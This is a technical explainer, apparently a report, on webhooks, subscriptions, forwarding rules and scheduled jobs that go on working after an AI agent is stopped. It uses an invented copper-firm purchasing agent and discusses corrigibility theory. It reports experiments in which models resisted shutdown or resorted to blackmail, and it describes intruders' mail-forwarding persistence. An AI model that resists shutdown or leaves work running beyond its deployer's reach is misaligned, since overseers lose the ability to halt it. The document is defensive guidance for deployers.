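# Webhooks, subscriptions and scheduled automations that outlive an AI agent

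## How work survives at outside services after an agent is stopped

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions and a surrounding program carries them out. It can read mail, fill in forms, call other companies' software and spend money, often over many steps and with nobody watching each one. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes such a system as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H is the harness (the program that gives the model its tools, memory and credentials), E is the environment in which its actions take effect, and U is the user or institution that delegates authority to it. An agent's deployer is the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for stopping it.

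Stopping an agent usually means ending the harness, the program that carries out the model's requests, because the model alone changes nothing. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous systems, gives the example of a model asked to send an email. The model only outputs a request, and sending the email depends on the program that holds the mail account. That program often has an OAuth grant, a recorded permission that lets one application act on an account at another service without the password, and it uses the grant by presenting a credential called a token. Perez concludes that a halt should target the program, since revoking a credential, closing an account or severing a connection will stop it whatever the model produces. This is right about the program the deployer runs, but an agent can also send instructions to programs that other companies run.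 Perez notes that a halted system "leaves behind tasks already scheduled and instructions already sent".

Killing an agent's process does not cancel the instructions it left with outside services. The operating system frees the process's memory and closes its network connections, but for a mail provider or broker this just means that a client has disconnected. Many programs connect for a second, leave an instruction and disconnect, so a service that treated a disconnection as a cancellation would be no use to them. Cancelling requires a separate request, which a dead process cannot send.

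*Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) examines how well 433 open-source agent systems clean up before they shut down. The systems ship as containers, which are packages of software that a platform such as Docker can start, stop and replace. Docker sends a container a stop signal, waits ten seconds by default, then kills it. Of the 22 systems that create sandboxes (isolated computing environments) or billable resources, 14 either never release them or release them only through shutdown code that does not run when the container is killed. Mastouri and colleagues based this finding on the source code and did not test it live, because that would have required paid accounts. When they ran systems to test their other predictions from code, 14 of 16 expected failures occurred.

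### The fields of a trigger

A sandbox left running costs money but doesn't start new work. A leftover trigger is more troublesome because it is a stored instruction to start work at a set time or when a set event occurs. The holder is the outside service that stores the trigger and acts on it.

Mail subscriptions in Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach Microsoft 365 mailboxes and files, illustrate most of a trigger's parts. In the example in *New-MgSubscription*, Microsoft's reference page for a command that creates subscriptions, the program supplies a type of change ("created"), what to watch (the messages in the signed-in user's inbox), a web address for the notices and an expiry time. Microsoft is the holder, the arrival of a message is the condition, sending a notice is the action, and the web address is the destination. The expiry time makes this subscription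 a lease, a registration that ends at a fixed time unless somebody renews it, but many triggers have no expiry time.

A deployer who searches the creator field of Microsoft 365 subscriptions for the agent will miss everything the agent set up on an employee's behalf. According to PnP, a community project that publishes code libraries for Microsoft 365, that field holds the signed-in person's identifier if the program was acting for someone, and the program's identifier if it was using its own permissions. Microsoft also lists an optional field for the application that created the subscription, which helps find these subscriptions, but only at Microsoft.

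Whether revoking a credential stops the work also depends on when the service checks it. An automation platform that sends mail from a user's account has to present a token at each run, so revoking the token or the underlying grant can stop the work, because the mail service should no longer accept the token. A broker checks who is placing an order when the order comes in. The order then stays on the broker's own books, and changing the password or revoking the token generally won't cancel it. *HGC* (2026), a specification for organisations that switch between agent providers, therefore treats stopping new runs, revoking authority and cancelling work as separate operations.

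Whether a leftover trigger can be listed or deleted depends on the service that holds it. Microsoft offers calls to read, renew and delete a subscription, but other services offer less control. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that some services can cancel a submitted request, block duplicates or report whether the request completed, while others can do only part of this.

### Callback and hosted triggers

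With a callback trigger, the holder only sends a message to the deployer's systems, which must be running for any work to follow. The Microsoft subscription is a callback trigger, and so is the usual kind of webhook, a web address registered with a service, which sends a message to that address when an event occurs. With a hosted trigger, the holder does the work itself. A mail-forwarding rule is a hosted trigger because the mail provider copies and sends the message on its own machines.

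Switching off the deployer's servers stops a callback trigger only until they return, and it has no effect on a hosted trigger. The holder keeps the callback's registration, so if a colleague restores the server from a backup in March, a notice that arrives afterwards can start the work again.

"The deployer's servers" has to include the agent and everything else that listens for events. In *Agyn* (2026), an open-source platform for running agents, an agent instance exists only while it has work to do. When a message arrives on a conversation thread, a notification service publishes an event. A separate orchestrator responds by fetching the agent's secrets, requesting an identity for it and starting a fresh instance with the saved files and thread history attached. If an operator kills the running instance but leaves the orchestrator running, the next message starts the agent again.

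A trigger's kind can also depend on where it sends its notices. If the agent points a mail subscription at an address on an automation platform instead of the deployer's own server, the notice starts a workflow there, and the subscription and workflow together behave as one hosted trigger. The holder's settings page looks much the same in both cases, apart from the address.

### One purchasing agent and eight leftovers

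Suppose, for example, that a small copper cookware firm deploys an agent to do its purchasing. Over a few months the agent sets up eight things, each for a sensible reason. It subscribes to changes in the purchasing inbox so that suppliers' quotes trigger it, and registers a webhook with the firm's payment processor to learn when payments clear. It creates a rule that forwards invoices to an outside bookkeeper, and a workflow on an automation platform that orders copper sheet when stock runs low. It schedules a task in a commercial AI assistant to ask suppliers for prices every Monday. It opens a paid account with a price-data company and places a limit order, an instruction to buy only at or below a stated price, for copper futures. Finally, it sets up a job on a blockchain that pays one overseas supplier each month. Independent computer operators earn a fee for running a small program,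 stored on the chain, that releases the money.

The terms below belong to this invented case. Real services differ on most of them, and on expiry especially.

| Item | Holder | Condition | Action and destination | Identity and credential | Expiry | Who can list or delete it | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail-change subscription | Mail provider | New message in the purchasing inbox | Notice to the agent's server | Agent's application, acting for the purchasing manager; token | Fixed date unless renewed | The application, through the provider's interface | Callback |
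| Payment webhook | Payment processor | Payment clears or fails | Notice to the agent's server | Firm's merchant account; key needed only to register | None | Administrators of the merchant account | Callback |
| Forwarding rule | Mail provider | Message with "invoice" in the subject | Copy to the bookkeeper's address | Manager's mailbox; no further credential | None | The manager; the mail administrator | Hosted |
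| Automation workflow | Automation platform | Stock figure below a set level | Purchase order to the copper supplier | Stored grants to the firm's spreadsheet and mail | None | The workflow's owner | Hosted |
| Scheduled assistant task | AI assistant company | Monday, 8 a.m. | Model run, then emails to suppliers | Manager's assistant account and its mail connection | None | The manager | Hosted |
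| Paid account | Price-data company | Monthly renewal date | Charge to the firm's card | Account in the agent's name; stored card details | Renews until cancelled | Whoever has the login | Hosted |
| Open limit order | Broker | Copper at or below the set price | Purchase of futures into the firm's account | Firm's brokerage account; no check after acceptance | On filling, cancellation or the broker's time limit | The account holder | Hosted |
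| Blockchain job | Network of independent operators | First day of the month | Payment to the supplier's address | Address that registered the job; money deposited in advance | When the deposit runs out | Anyone can read it; only the holder of one private key can cancel it | Hosted |

On a Friday the firm shuts down its server and deletes the agent. Notices about new mail and payments go to an address that no longer responds. The other six items keep running, and some trigger others. On Monday the assistant asks for prices. A supplier replies with a draft invoice attached, and the forwarding rule sends it to the bookkeeper. On Tuesday a warehouse worker updates the stock sheet, and the workflow orders more copper.

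The firm may well have to pay for that copper, because the supplier has been filling the workflow's orders for months and nobody has told it of any change. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that, at common law, revoking an agent's authority ends its actual authority, but a principal who has held the agent out as authorised stays bound to a third party who deals with it in good faith and without notice of the revocation.

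*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, describes a similar case. An Australian telecommunications firm's incident-management bot kept dispatching field technicians in error while staff tried to stop it. Stopping the bot did not recall the people and equipment it had already sent out.

### Shutdown and the things an agent creates

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) raised this concern in *Corrigibility*, before any of these products existed. They called an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or turn it off, and they asked how to build a capable system that does so. One requirement is that the system must preserve the programmers' ability to shut it down even as it creates new subsystems, so it should create new agents only if they are corrigible too. The Monday task closely matches this case, since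 it starts a model with access to a mailbox. A limit order isn't an agent, but it also remains active after the agent that placed it is stopped.

Soares and colleagues then showed how a natural design fails the requirement. Let U_N score how well ordinary work goes and U_S score how well the system shuts down. The agent takes an action a₁; the programmers press the shutdown button or leave it alone; the agent acts again. To stop the agent from caring whether they press it, the designers add a compensating term f:

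- button not pressed: U = U_N
- button pressed: U = U_S + f(a₁), where f(a₁) = E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] − E[U_S | pressed; a₁]

U_S cancels when we take expectations in the second case. The agent's expected utility is then E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] whether or not anyone presses the button, and it chooses a₁ on that quantity alone. If one option is better for ordinary work by a tiny amount ε and another is better for a later shutdown by a huge amount δ, the agent takes the first, however small ε and however large δ. In the paper's example, an agent writing control software for heavy construction machinery will not give up any performance at its ordinary work to make the machines halt when the button is pressed. Similarly, the purchasing agent would prefer a workflow with no end date to one with an end date because it saves a minute of setup.

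The agent in the proof shuts down when told but places no value on whether its creations do, so the result doesn't depend on a wish to survive. The proof concerns an idealised maximiser in a three-step model, which is quite different from a language model with a mailbox. Still, roughly this kind of indifference explains leftover triggers better than resistance to shutdown does, because agents leave most triggers in the ordinary course of a task. Somebody asked the cookware agent to keep copper in stock, and a standing workflow is a reasonable way to do that.

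There is no count of how many triggers are left on purpose and how many by oversight, so any judgement rests on what triggers are for and on some indirect evidence. The leftovers that Mastouri and colleagues found come from cleanup code that a kill skips or that developers never wrote. Perez's review of shutdown experiments reports that some models resisted or blackmailed in 79 to 97 per cent of runs when they faced engineered dilemmas. In a benchmark of realistic and harmless scenarios, resisting shutdown was among the least frequent kinds of misbehaviour, at about 16 per cent, which is still not negligible. The motive changes little about what the deployer has to remove, because a workflow left on purpose sits in the same list and runs the same way as one left by oversight.

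The 2015 paper also notes that it is unclear what "shut down" should mean once a system has begun work in the world. If the system is halfway through constructing a building, halting the machinery at once may endanger people nearby, but dismantling the work would keep parts of the system active for hours or days. The cookware firm has a milder version of this problem, because cancelling the eight items takes separate requests to several holders, and somebody needs working credentials until the last item is cancelled.

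### Lasting permission and lasting memory

People often call an agent "persistent" without saying what persists. Zhu and Cai distinguish six things that can: the state of a conversation, a task that can pause and resume, memories of past episodes, learned skills, changes in the environment, and authority, meaning credentials or permissions that outlast the interaction in which someone granted them. They argue that durable permissions carry a different kind of risk from durable memory, because a scheduled agent that can keep changing live systems may encounter new policies, expired assumptions or people nobody had considered.

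At the cookware firm, buying requires credentials but no memory. The stock workflow can buy a good deal even though it holds no record of why anyone wanted the copper, while an agent that remembers every supplier can buy nothing without credentials. Wiping the agent's memory therefore removes none of the eight items, and it may destroy the only record that they exist. An ordinary restart can also erase an agent's memory by accident. Of the 265 systems in the Mastouri study that need to keep state between requests, 99 lose some of it when their process restarts.

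Zhu and Cai ask that standing authority come with explicit renewal conditions, revocation, spending limits, checkpoints and audit records. Five of the eight items in the table would run indefinitely without anyone renewing them. Research has paid less attention to standing authority than to memory. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) coded 435 works on agents that keep state between tasks, a selection they describe as a map of the field and not a census. Only 72 dealt with what permits a stored item to influence an action, the fewest for any of the six properties they tracked, and 27 offered a way to roll back the effects of a bad record.

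## Webhooks and notification subscriptions: expiry, renewal and redelivery

The cookware firm's agent left behind two callback triggers: a mail subscription with an end date and a payment webhook without one. Either can restart the work if someone brings a server back up at the same address while notices are still arriving. That period depends on when each registration ends and how long the service holding it keeps retrying notices that no server has accepted.

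### From request to expiry at Microsoft Graph

When a program asks to watch a mailbox, Microsoft Graph first checks the endpoint, the server that will receive notices at the callback address. Microsoft's *Receive change notifications through webhooks* explains that Graph sends the endpoint a string called a validation token, which the endpoint must return as plain text within ten seconds. Graph creates the subscription and returns its ID only if the right string comes back. The program also chooses a secret, which Graph includes in every notice so that the endpoint can reject forgeries.

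To renew a Microsoft Graph subscription, the program sends a later expiry time for the same ID. The same call can also change the callback address, so an address recorded at registration may be out of date. To end the subscription early, the program sends a delete request with the ID. If it does neither, Graph deletes the subscription when the expiry time passes.

Graph refuses a second subscription for the same resource and type of change, and the error message gives the ID of the existing one. The error can incidentally alert a deployer to a leftover subscription. If a replacement agent gets it when subscribing to the purchasing inbox, its predecessor's subscription is probably still active.

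Programs have limited freedom over the expiry time. Microsoft raises anything under 45 minutes to 45 minutes, and Microsoft's *Set up notifications for changes in resource data* gives a maximum for each type of resource. Some of the maximums are:

| What the subscription watches | Maximum in minutes | In hours or days |
|---|---|---|
| Teams presence (whether someone is online) | 60 | 1 hour |
| Teams shift schedules | 360 | 6 hours |
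| Outlook mail, with message data in the notice | 1,440 | 1 day |
| Teams chat messages | 4,320 | 3 days |
| Outlook mail, events and contacts, without that data | 10,080 | 7 days |
| Users and groups | 41,760 | 29 days |
| OneDrive files and SharePoint lists | 42,300 | 29 days 9 hours |
| Security alerts | 43,200 | 30 days |

A program can also register an address for lifecycle notices, which concern the subscription itself. Microsoft's *Reduce missing subscriptions and change notifications* describes three kinds. Microsoft sends the first when the subscription or its access token is about to expire or an administrator has revoked the application's permission, the second when it has removed the subscription, and the third when some notifications may have gone missing. Microsoft designed these notices to keep notifications coming, which is the opposite of what a deployer wants after a shutdown.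 A program that follows Microsoft's advice on all three will renew the subscription, recreate it if it disappears and catch up on whatever it missed without anyone asking it to.

The access token generally lasts about an hour. Once it expires, Graph stops delivering notices, but it retries each one for up to four hours in case the program refreshes the token. A subscription whose program has stopped running will usually stop sending notices well before its expiry date. The subscription still exists, though, and a restored program can reauthorise it and restart the notices, so the expiry date matters to a deployer, not the date of the last notice.

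### Password resets and revoked permissions

Resetting the purchasing manager's password may end the mail subscription, depending on how the agent signed in. Microsoft's *Subscription lifetime changes for Outlook resources* (2019) announced that subscriptions to mail, calendars, contacts and tasks would end automatically when the password of the user who created them changed, or when an administrator disabled that user's account. This applies only to subscriptions created with the user's token, so a password reset does not affect any that the agent created with the application's own permissions.

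Microsoft advises a program that loses a subscription this way to recreate it at once, and to ask the user to sign in again if that fails. Unique's *Outlook Semantic MCP*, a connector between AI models and Outlook mailboxes, instead deletes its record of the subscription and waits for the user to reconnect.

The removal notice may not arrive. Gentles (2023), in *How to receive lifecycle notifications for event subscriptions*, reported on Microsoft's support forum that changing the subscribed user's password produced no lifecycle notice. That is one user's experience, and a setup mistake could explain it, but it's a reason to check the list of subscriptions after a password reset instead of waiting for a notice.

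Revoking the application's permission stops notices less abruptly. Graph sends the program a reauthorisation request, and notices may continue for a while before delivery pauses. If an administrator restores the permission before the subscription expires, perhaps for an unrelated purpose, the program can reauthorise it and notices resume.

### Who can see a Graph subscription

By default, an application can list only the subscriptions it created, either for the signed-in user it is acting for or, if it acts under its own permissions, for anyone in the organisation. Listing other applications' subscriptions requires the `Subscription.Read.All` permission. With that permission, Microsoft returns every application's subscriptions for the signed-in user, or every subscription in the organisation if that user is a Global Administrator.

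An administrator who can list a subscription can't necessarily delete it. In *graph api*, a thread on Microsoft's support forum, an administrator listed every application's subscriptions but got an error when trying to open one that belonged to another application. The administrator noted that Microsoft documents cross-application access only for listing subscriptions, not for reading, updating or deleting one. The firm should therefore delete the agent's subscriptions while it can still sign in as the agent's application.

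The list can also look empty when it isn't. Prioste (2022), in *Graph Api Subscription List Empty*, asked why the list call returned nothing when requests for individual subscriptions worked. Another user replied that around 30 empty pages can come before the first result. In that case, a script that reads only the first page would miss any subscriptions the agent left behind.

### Google's watches and channels

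Google offers less visibility. A program asks Gmail to watch a mailbox and names a topic in Cloud Pub/Sub, Google's message queue. When the mailbox changes, Gmail sends a notice to that topic, and Pub/Sub either pushes the notice to an endpoint or holds it until a program collects it. According to Google's *Push Notifications*, the program must repeat the watch request at least every seven days, and Google recommends doing so daily. If a program renews daily, its watch will almost always have more than six days left when somebody kills the program. A separate stop call should end new notices within a few minutes.

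Google Calendar and Google Drive use notification channels, which each link one watched resource to one callback address. A Calendar channel lasts seven days by default, according to Google's *Events*. For Drive, Nango, a company that sells software for connecting applications, gives a maximum of 24 hours for a single file and seven days for all changes. Channels don't renew automatically, according to Google's *Get push notifications*, so the program has to open a new one with a new ID. The old and new channels usually overlap, and an agent stopped during the overlap leaves both open.

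Stopping a channel early requires its ID and the ID of the watched resource. If an ordinary user's account created the channel, Google's *Notifications for resource changes* says only that user can stop it, and only through the same client application. Google's library for Drive channels has a call for stopping them but none for listing them. The agent's records may therefore be the only list, and a firm that deletes the agent before stopping its channels may have to wait for them to expire. However, every notice carries both IDs, so the firm can recover them by leaving a listener running that records notices without acting on them.

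Google's newer Workspace Events service is more like Graph. According to Google's *REST Resource*, its subscriptions last up to seven days, or up to four hours if the notifications include the changed data (24 hours in some organisations). It also has a call for listing subscriptions.

### Webhooks with no end date

A webhook at Stripe, the payment company, belongs to the merchant's account and has no end date. Stripe allows up to 16 event destinations per account, and administrators can see them in its dashboard. According to Stripe's *Manage webhook endpoints*, a program can also list them if its key has permission to read webhook settings. That permission covers the whole account, so one application can find a webhook that another application left.

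A Stripe key that can create webhooks but can't read customer records can still register an endpoint that receives customer events, and Stripe then lets the key read those events. Stripe advises people to set up webhooks by hand in the dashboard where possible. This would suit the cookware firm, because its agent wouldn't need permission to create webhooks, and without that permission it couldn't leave a Stripe webhook behind.

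GitHub works in much the same way. A webhook belongs to a repository or an organisation and stays until somebody removes it. Administrators can see it in the settings, whichever program created it. So the registrations with no end date are easier to find than Google's channels, which expire within about a week.

### Leases and the jobs that renew them

Graph and Google subscriptions are leases, an idea that Cary Gray and David Cheriton set out in *Leases* (1989) for file servers. When a computer keeps a local copy of a shared file, the server has to make sure the computer won't go on using the old copy before it lets anyone else change the file. A crashed computer can't respond to the server, so Gray and Cheriton let each computer rely on its copy only for a fixed term. The server then either gets the computer's agreement to the change or waits for the term to end. A crashed computer can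 therefore delay others for one term at most. Shorter terms reduce this delay but require more renewals. Gray and Cheriton found that short terms performed well.

Requiring renewal also works when an agent has stopped running, because its subscription expires even if nobody knows it exists. Hookdeck's *Guide to Microsoft Graph Webhooks* attributes Graph's short subscription lifetimes to the need to limit harm from abandoned subscriptions. Hookdeck sells webhook delivery software and doesn't speak for Microsoft, but the explanation is plausible.

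If a renewal fails because of a bug or an outage, notifications stop without any error, and the firm may find out that it missed events only when a supplier asks why nobody answered a quote. Developers therefore automate renewals and run the job somewhere reliable, which may well be on another company's servers. Nango, for instance, suggests renewing a Drive channel with a scheduled job on its own platform. If such a job renews a seven-day subscription every day, shutting down the agent doesn't stop the renewals, and the subscription can last for years.

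AI agents can now get ready-made instructions for renewing subscriptions from skills.sh, a directory of instruction files called skills. One skill, *gws-events-renew*, gives an agent a command that renews every Google Workspace subscription due to expire within a set time, and its summary recommends running the command as a scheduled job. Another, *recipe-watch-drive-changes* (2026), which has 31,400 installs, includes steps to create a subscription, list the active ones and renew before expiry, but no step to delete one. The recipe sets each notice to include the changed data, which reduces the subscription's maximum life to between 4 and 24 hours, so in practice somebody has to schedule the renewals.

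A subscription can also outlast the software that managed it. Nango warns that if a user deletes a connection on its platform while the Drive channel is still active, Google may keep sending notifications. The channel should still expire within a week, because the job that renewed it no longer has access.

A deployer has to look for whatever renews a lease to find out whether it will end. If the holder offers a list call, an easy test is to read the expiry date twice, a day apart. If the date has moved, something is still renewing the subscription, but an unchanged date proves little because the renewal job may run weekly.

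### Retries, disabled endpoints and manual replay

When a holder sends a notice and gets no reply, it can't tell whether the notice or the reply went missing. If it doesn't resend the notice, the receiver may never get it, and if it does, the receiver may get it twice. Most holders resend, which engineers call at-least-once delivery.

The waits between attempts usually grow, a pattern called exponential backoff, to give a failing server time to recover. Resend, an email-sending service, says it tries immediately, then after 5 seconds, 5 minutes, 30 minutes, 2 hours, 5 hours, 10 hours and another 10 hours, with each wait starting when the previous attempt fails. The waits add up to 27 hours, 35 minutes and 5 seconds, and half of the eight attempts fall within the first 36 minutes. A server that comes back the next morning may therefore receive nothing for hours, then get an event from the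 previous day. Microsoft warns that missed notices can take up to four hours to arrive after an endpoint comes back online.

Webhook Relay's comparison of providers' retry policies describes GitHub as the least forgiving, with one delivery attempt and no automatic retry, although an administrator can resend a notice by hand. *Webhooks retry after an error*, a thread on Shopify's developer forum, describes eight failed attempts over four hours.

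| Holder | Automatic retries | What repeated failure leads to | Manual replay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe | Up to 3 days | Endpoint disabled after 3 days of failures | 15 days from the dashboard, 30 days by command line | Stripe; Webhook Relay for the disabling |
| Shopify | 8 failures over 4 hours | Subscription deleted if a program made it through the Admin API | None described; programs fetch the data again | *Webhooks retry after an error* |
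| GitHub | None | None described | From the repository's settings | Webhook Relay |
| Microsoft Graph | Up to 4 hours | Notices delayed or dropped, for minutes at a time | None; programs query for the changes | Microsoft |

The retry windows for Stripe and Graph come from the companies' own documentation. Those for Shopify and GitHub come from second-hand sources, so a deployer should check them before relying on them.

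Automatic disabling depends on failed deliveries, so a webhook with a dead endpoint stays active if there are no events to send. A webhook that reports disputed payments might have nothing to send for a year and still be active at the end of it. A webhook can also stay active if a server at the old address answers everything with a success code, as a badly configured placeholder page might. Justt's *Webhook Retry Mechanism* counts any reply in the success range as a delivery, even if the text of the reply reports an error. Shopify's deletion rule also does not apply to subscriptions that a developer listed in the application's configuration file.

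Disabling an endpoint is also reversible, so deleting the registration is safer. Justt disables an endpoint after five days of continuous failure, but anyone with access to the dashboard can turn it back on. Stripe continues its retries if someone disables an endpoint and re-enables it before the next retry is due. Justt also lets the receiving server permanently stop deliveries to itself by returning a specific reply code.

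### How long an endpoint must stay dark

Suppose that the deployer switches off an endpoint at time 0, and that nothing renews its registrations after that. Registration i has a remaining lease Lᵢ and a retry window Rᵢ. The last event that can produce a notice happens just before Lᵢ, and the holder may keep retrying that notice for a further Rᵢ. The quiet period T, the time for which the endpoint must stay dark, is therefore at least the largest such sum:

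T ≥ max (Lᵢ + Rᵢ)

If any registration has no expiry, its L is infinite and so is T. Waiting won't help, so somebody has to delete the registration or make sure that nothing ever answers at that address again.

Suppose the cookware firm shuts down at 5 p.m. on a Friday. It uses Stripe to process payments, and its agent was watching a SharePoint list of stock levels as well as the inbox. The agent had renewed the inbox subscription on Thursday at 5 p.m. for the full seven days. It had renewed the stock list subscription ten days before the shutdown, for the full 29 days and 9 hours.

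| Registration | L | R | L + R | Last possible notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox at Microsoft Graph | 6 days | 4 hours | 6 days 4 hours | The next Thursday, 9 p.m. |
| Stock list at Microsoft Graph | 19 days 9 hours | 4 hours | 19 days 13 hours | The third Thursday, 6 a.m. |
| Payment webhook at Stripe | No end | 3 days | No end | Never |

No wait is long enough while the Stripe webhook exists. If the firm deletes it, Stripe stops retrying once it finds the endpoint gone, and the quiet period drops to 19 days and 13 hours. Strictly, the firm should also add the time a holder takes to first attempt a notice, which Microsoft puts at up to an hour for SharePoint lists. If the firm deletes both Graph subscriptions as well, L falls to zero. Microsoft doesn't say whether deletion also cancels retries already under way, so the firm would be prudent to wait the remaining four hours.

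Several things can make the true figure larger. Someone might manually resend a Stripe event up to 30 days after it happened. An intermediary may also hold notices for longer than the original sender would. Hookdeck, for example, accepts Graph's notices within milliseconds and queues them for the customer's server. Microsoft then counts them as delivered, so the figure depends on how long Hookdeck keeps them. For Gmail, it depends on the storage time set in Pub/Sub. Google describes retries for Calendar and Drive after certain server errors but gives no time limit, so the firm can't calculate R for either. Some AI assistants also start tasks from such notices, which arrive at the assistant company's servers, and the firm can't switch those off.

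A business that can't stay offline for three weeks can restore its server at a new address and leave the old address disabled. Notifications sent to the old address will then fail, and someone has to decide which registrations to recreate. The business should still check what the restored software does at startup, because a program with the old subscription IDs and valid credentials could renew its Graph subscriptions and move them to the new address in the same request.

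### Restarting without repeating old work

A restored agent can look for work itself even if the quiet period is perfectly observed. Microsoft advises programs that may have missed notices to query for everything that changed in the meantime. Google suggests falling back on the mailbox's history, and the Shopify thread recommends a regular job that fetches important data again. This is good advice for ordinary outages, but if the cookware agent follows it after three weeks away, it will find three weeks of suppliers' quotes in the inbox and may start buying copper, even though it never received a notice. The firm needs to start the agent with its ability to send and spend turned off, and have a person review the backlog.

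A webhook receiver needs to check how old each event is, and Stripe's signature check doesn't do this. Stripe signs each message together with a timestamp, and its software libraries reject any message whose timestamp is more than five minutes old. This protects against an attacker who records a message and sends it again later. But Stripe creates a new timestamp and signature for every delivery attempt, so a payment event from Tuesday that it retries on Friday passes the check.

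The firm should compare the creation time recorded in the event with the time of the shutdown. Stripe warns developers not to use that field to order events or detect duplicates, because it records whole seconds and two events can share one. A one-second difference hardly matters for a cutoff, though. The server should answer an unwanted event with a success code, because an error would make Stripe send it again.

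Discarding an event doesn't undo what happened. If a customer paid on Saturday, the firm has the money whether or not it processes the notice, and it should look up the payment's current state at Stripe. This is more reliable than replaying the backlog because Stripe doesn't guarantee the order of events, and its older style of event contains a snapshot of the payment that may be days out of date.

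To guard against duplicates, Stripe recommends recording the ID of every event and skipping any already recorded. Its sample code marks an event as in progress before starting work on it. If the server stops between those two steps, the event stays marked, and the server will skip the retry even though the work wasn't done. For a copper order, that is probably better than processing the event twice, since a missing order is easier to fix than a double one.

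The record of IDs also has to survive the shutdown. If the firm restores its server from Tuesday's backup, every event the server handled between Wednesday and Friday will look new. Stripe's call for recovering a backlog can return some of those events, because it includes any event that Stripe failed to deliver to even one of the account's endpoints. Stripe also occasionally creates two events with different IDs for the same occurrence. To catch these duplicates, the server has to compare the event type and the ID of the payment or customer involved.

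### Callback addresses that pass to someone else

A webhook's destination is only a web address, and the holder will send notices to whoever controls it. Suppose the cookware agent's developers registered a domain for the pilot project and pointed the payment webhook there. The firm ends the project and stops paying for the domain, and a year later a stranger registers it. Stripe has no reason to notice the change of owner. If the stranger sets up a server that accepts the messages, the failures that might have led Stripe to disable the endpoint stop.

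The usual security checks don't prevent this. Signatures and shared secrets let the receiver verify the sender, but they don't show the sender that the receiver has changed. Google requires a valid certificate that matches the address, but a domain's new owner can get one. Graph's validation handshake shows that the server answered correctly when the program created the subscription, which may have been months earlier if something has kept renewing it.

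The data the stranger receives depends on the holder. A basic Graph notice identifies the mailbox and the message but doesn't include the message text. It also contains the shared secret, which the stranger could use to forge notices to any other endpoint that relies on the same secret. A Stripe snapshot event can include customer or payment details. Stripe also waits for a reply to some events. Firms that issue payment cards through Stripe can use one of these events to approve purchases as they happen, so a stranger at that address might be able to interfere with the decisions.

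A lease limits the exposure unless a job is still renewing it, but a webhook with no end date exposes the firm until someone deletes it. The firm should therefore delete its registrations before it gives up a domain. If it can't be sure it has found them all, it can renew the domain for a few more years, which costs very little.

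## Mailbox forwarding and inbox rules

The cookware firm's agent left a rule in the purchasing manager's mailbox that forwards invoices to an outside bookkeeper. The rule is a hosted trigger with no expiry date, so neither switching off a server nor waiting will stop it.

### How a mail server applies a rule

A mail rule has a condition and one or more actions. Microsoft's *How do Exchange Server rules work?* (2007) describes the process in Exchange, the mail server software behind Microsoft 365. When a message arrives, the server compares properties such as the sender's name or the words in the body with fixed values in the rule. If they match, the server carries out the actions, which can include forwarding, replying to, moving or deleting the message. The server does all of this during delivery, so the rule works even when no mail program is open.

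When a mailbox has several rules, Exchange applies them in order, starting with the lowest number. A rule can stop Exchange from processing any later ones, according to *New-InboxRule*, Microsoft's reference page for the command that creates rules. Deleting a leftover rule can therefore bring another into effect. Suppose the agent's invoice rule stops further processing, and an old rule later in the order deletes everything from a supplier the firm once had a dispute with. Once the agent's rule is gone, the old rule will start deleting that supplier's invoices.

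A few actions, such as printing a message or playing a sound, need Outlook, Microsoft's mail program, and wait until the user next opens it. Microsoft calls rules with these actions client-only. Its help page says that checking for words in the subject line also makes a rule client-only, yet the `New-InboxRule` command offers the same condition without using Outlook. The cookware firm's rule looks for "invoice" in the subject, so the firm should test it by closing every copy of Outlook and sending the manager a dummy invoice.

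Inbox rules have no expiry field, but an agent can add a condition that the message arrived before a certain date. The rule then stops matching new mail on that date, although it still appears in the list of rules.

### Other settings that redirect mail or grant access

Inbox rules are only one place to look. Exchange keeps several related settings separately, and each has its own command for listing it.

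| Setting | Who can create it | What it does | Listing command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox rule | The user or an administrator | Acts on matching messages in one mailbox | `Get-InboxRule` |
| Account-level forwarding | The user or an administrator | Sends all new mail to another address, with or without keeping a copy | `Get-Mailbox` |
| Transport rule | An administrator | Acts on matching mail across the whole organisation | `Get-TransportRule` |
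| Delegated access | The user or an administrator | Lets another account work in the mailbox | `Get-MailboxPermission`, for access to the whole mailbox |
| Automatic calendar handling | An administrator | Accepts or declines meeting requests, mostly for rooms and equipment | `Get-CalendarProcessing` |

When a mailbox has both an internal and an external forwarding address set at the account level, Exchange uses only the internal one, according to Microsoft's *Responding to a compromised email account*. An administrator who clears only the internal address may therefore start sending mail outside the firm.

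Delegated access does nothing until somebody uses it, so it isn't a trigger. But a delegate signs in with a separate account. If the agent had its own account with access to the manager's mailbox, changing the manager's password would not end that access. The same can be true of an application that holds an OAuth grant.

Inbox rules can also select calendar messages, so a rule that forwards meeting requests belongs in the first row of the table even though it affects the calendar.

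### Business email compromise

The best evidence on inbox rules that outlive an incident response comes from fraud. In business email compromise, an intruder typically takes over a work mailbox, or imitates its owner, to get a company to send money to the wrong account. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 24,768 such complaints in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. Only investment fraud cost more. Bank transfers made up 86 per cent of the payment types complainants reported. *FBI Releases 2025 Internet Crime Report*, from the law firm Adams and Reese, gives 21,442 complaints and $2.77 billion in losses for 2024, so losses grew by about 10 per cent in a year.

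These figures cover only the cases that people reported. They also don't separate frauds that used a mailbox rule from frauds that needed only a convincing email or phone call, so they can't show how much money criminals stole using rules. Microsoft's *All you need to know about automatic email forwarding in Exchange Online* (2021) calls forwarding rules "a very common tactic" after an account takeover but gives no rate.

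There is firmer evidence that the rules survive. *Email Collection* (2020), entry T1114.003 in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' methods, covers the use of forwarding rules to collect sensitive information. It warns that intruders can keep receiving a victim's mail after administrators reset the password. It names five groups that have forwarded or redirected victims' mail. One of them, Star Blizzard, used forwarding to keep its access after such a reset. Another, LAPSUS$, created a transport rule that sent all of an organisation's incoming and outgoing mail to a new account, and a search of individual mailboxes would not have found it.

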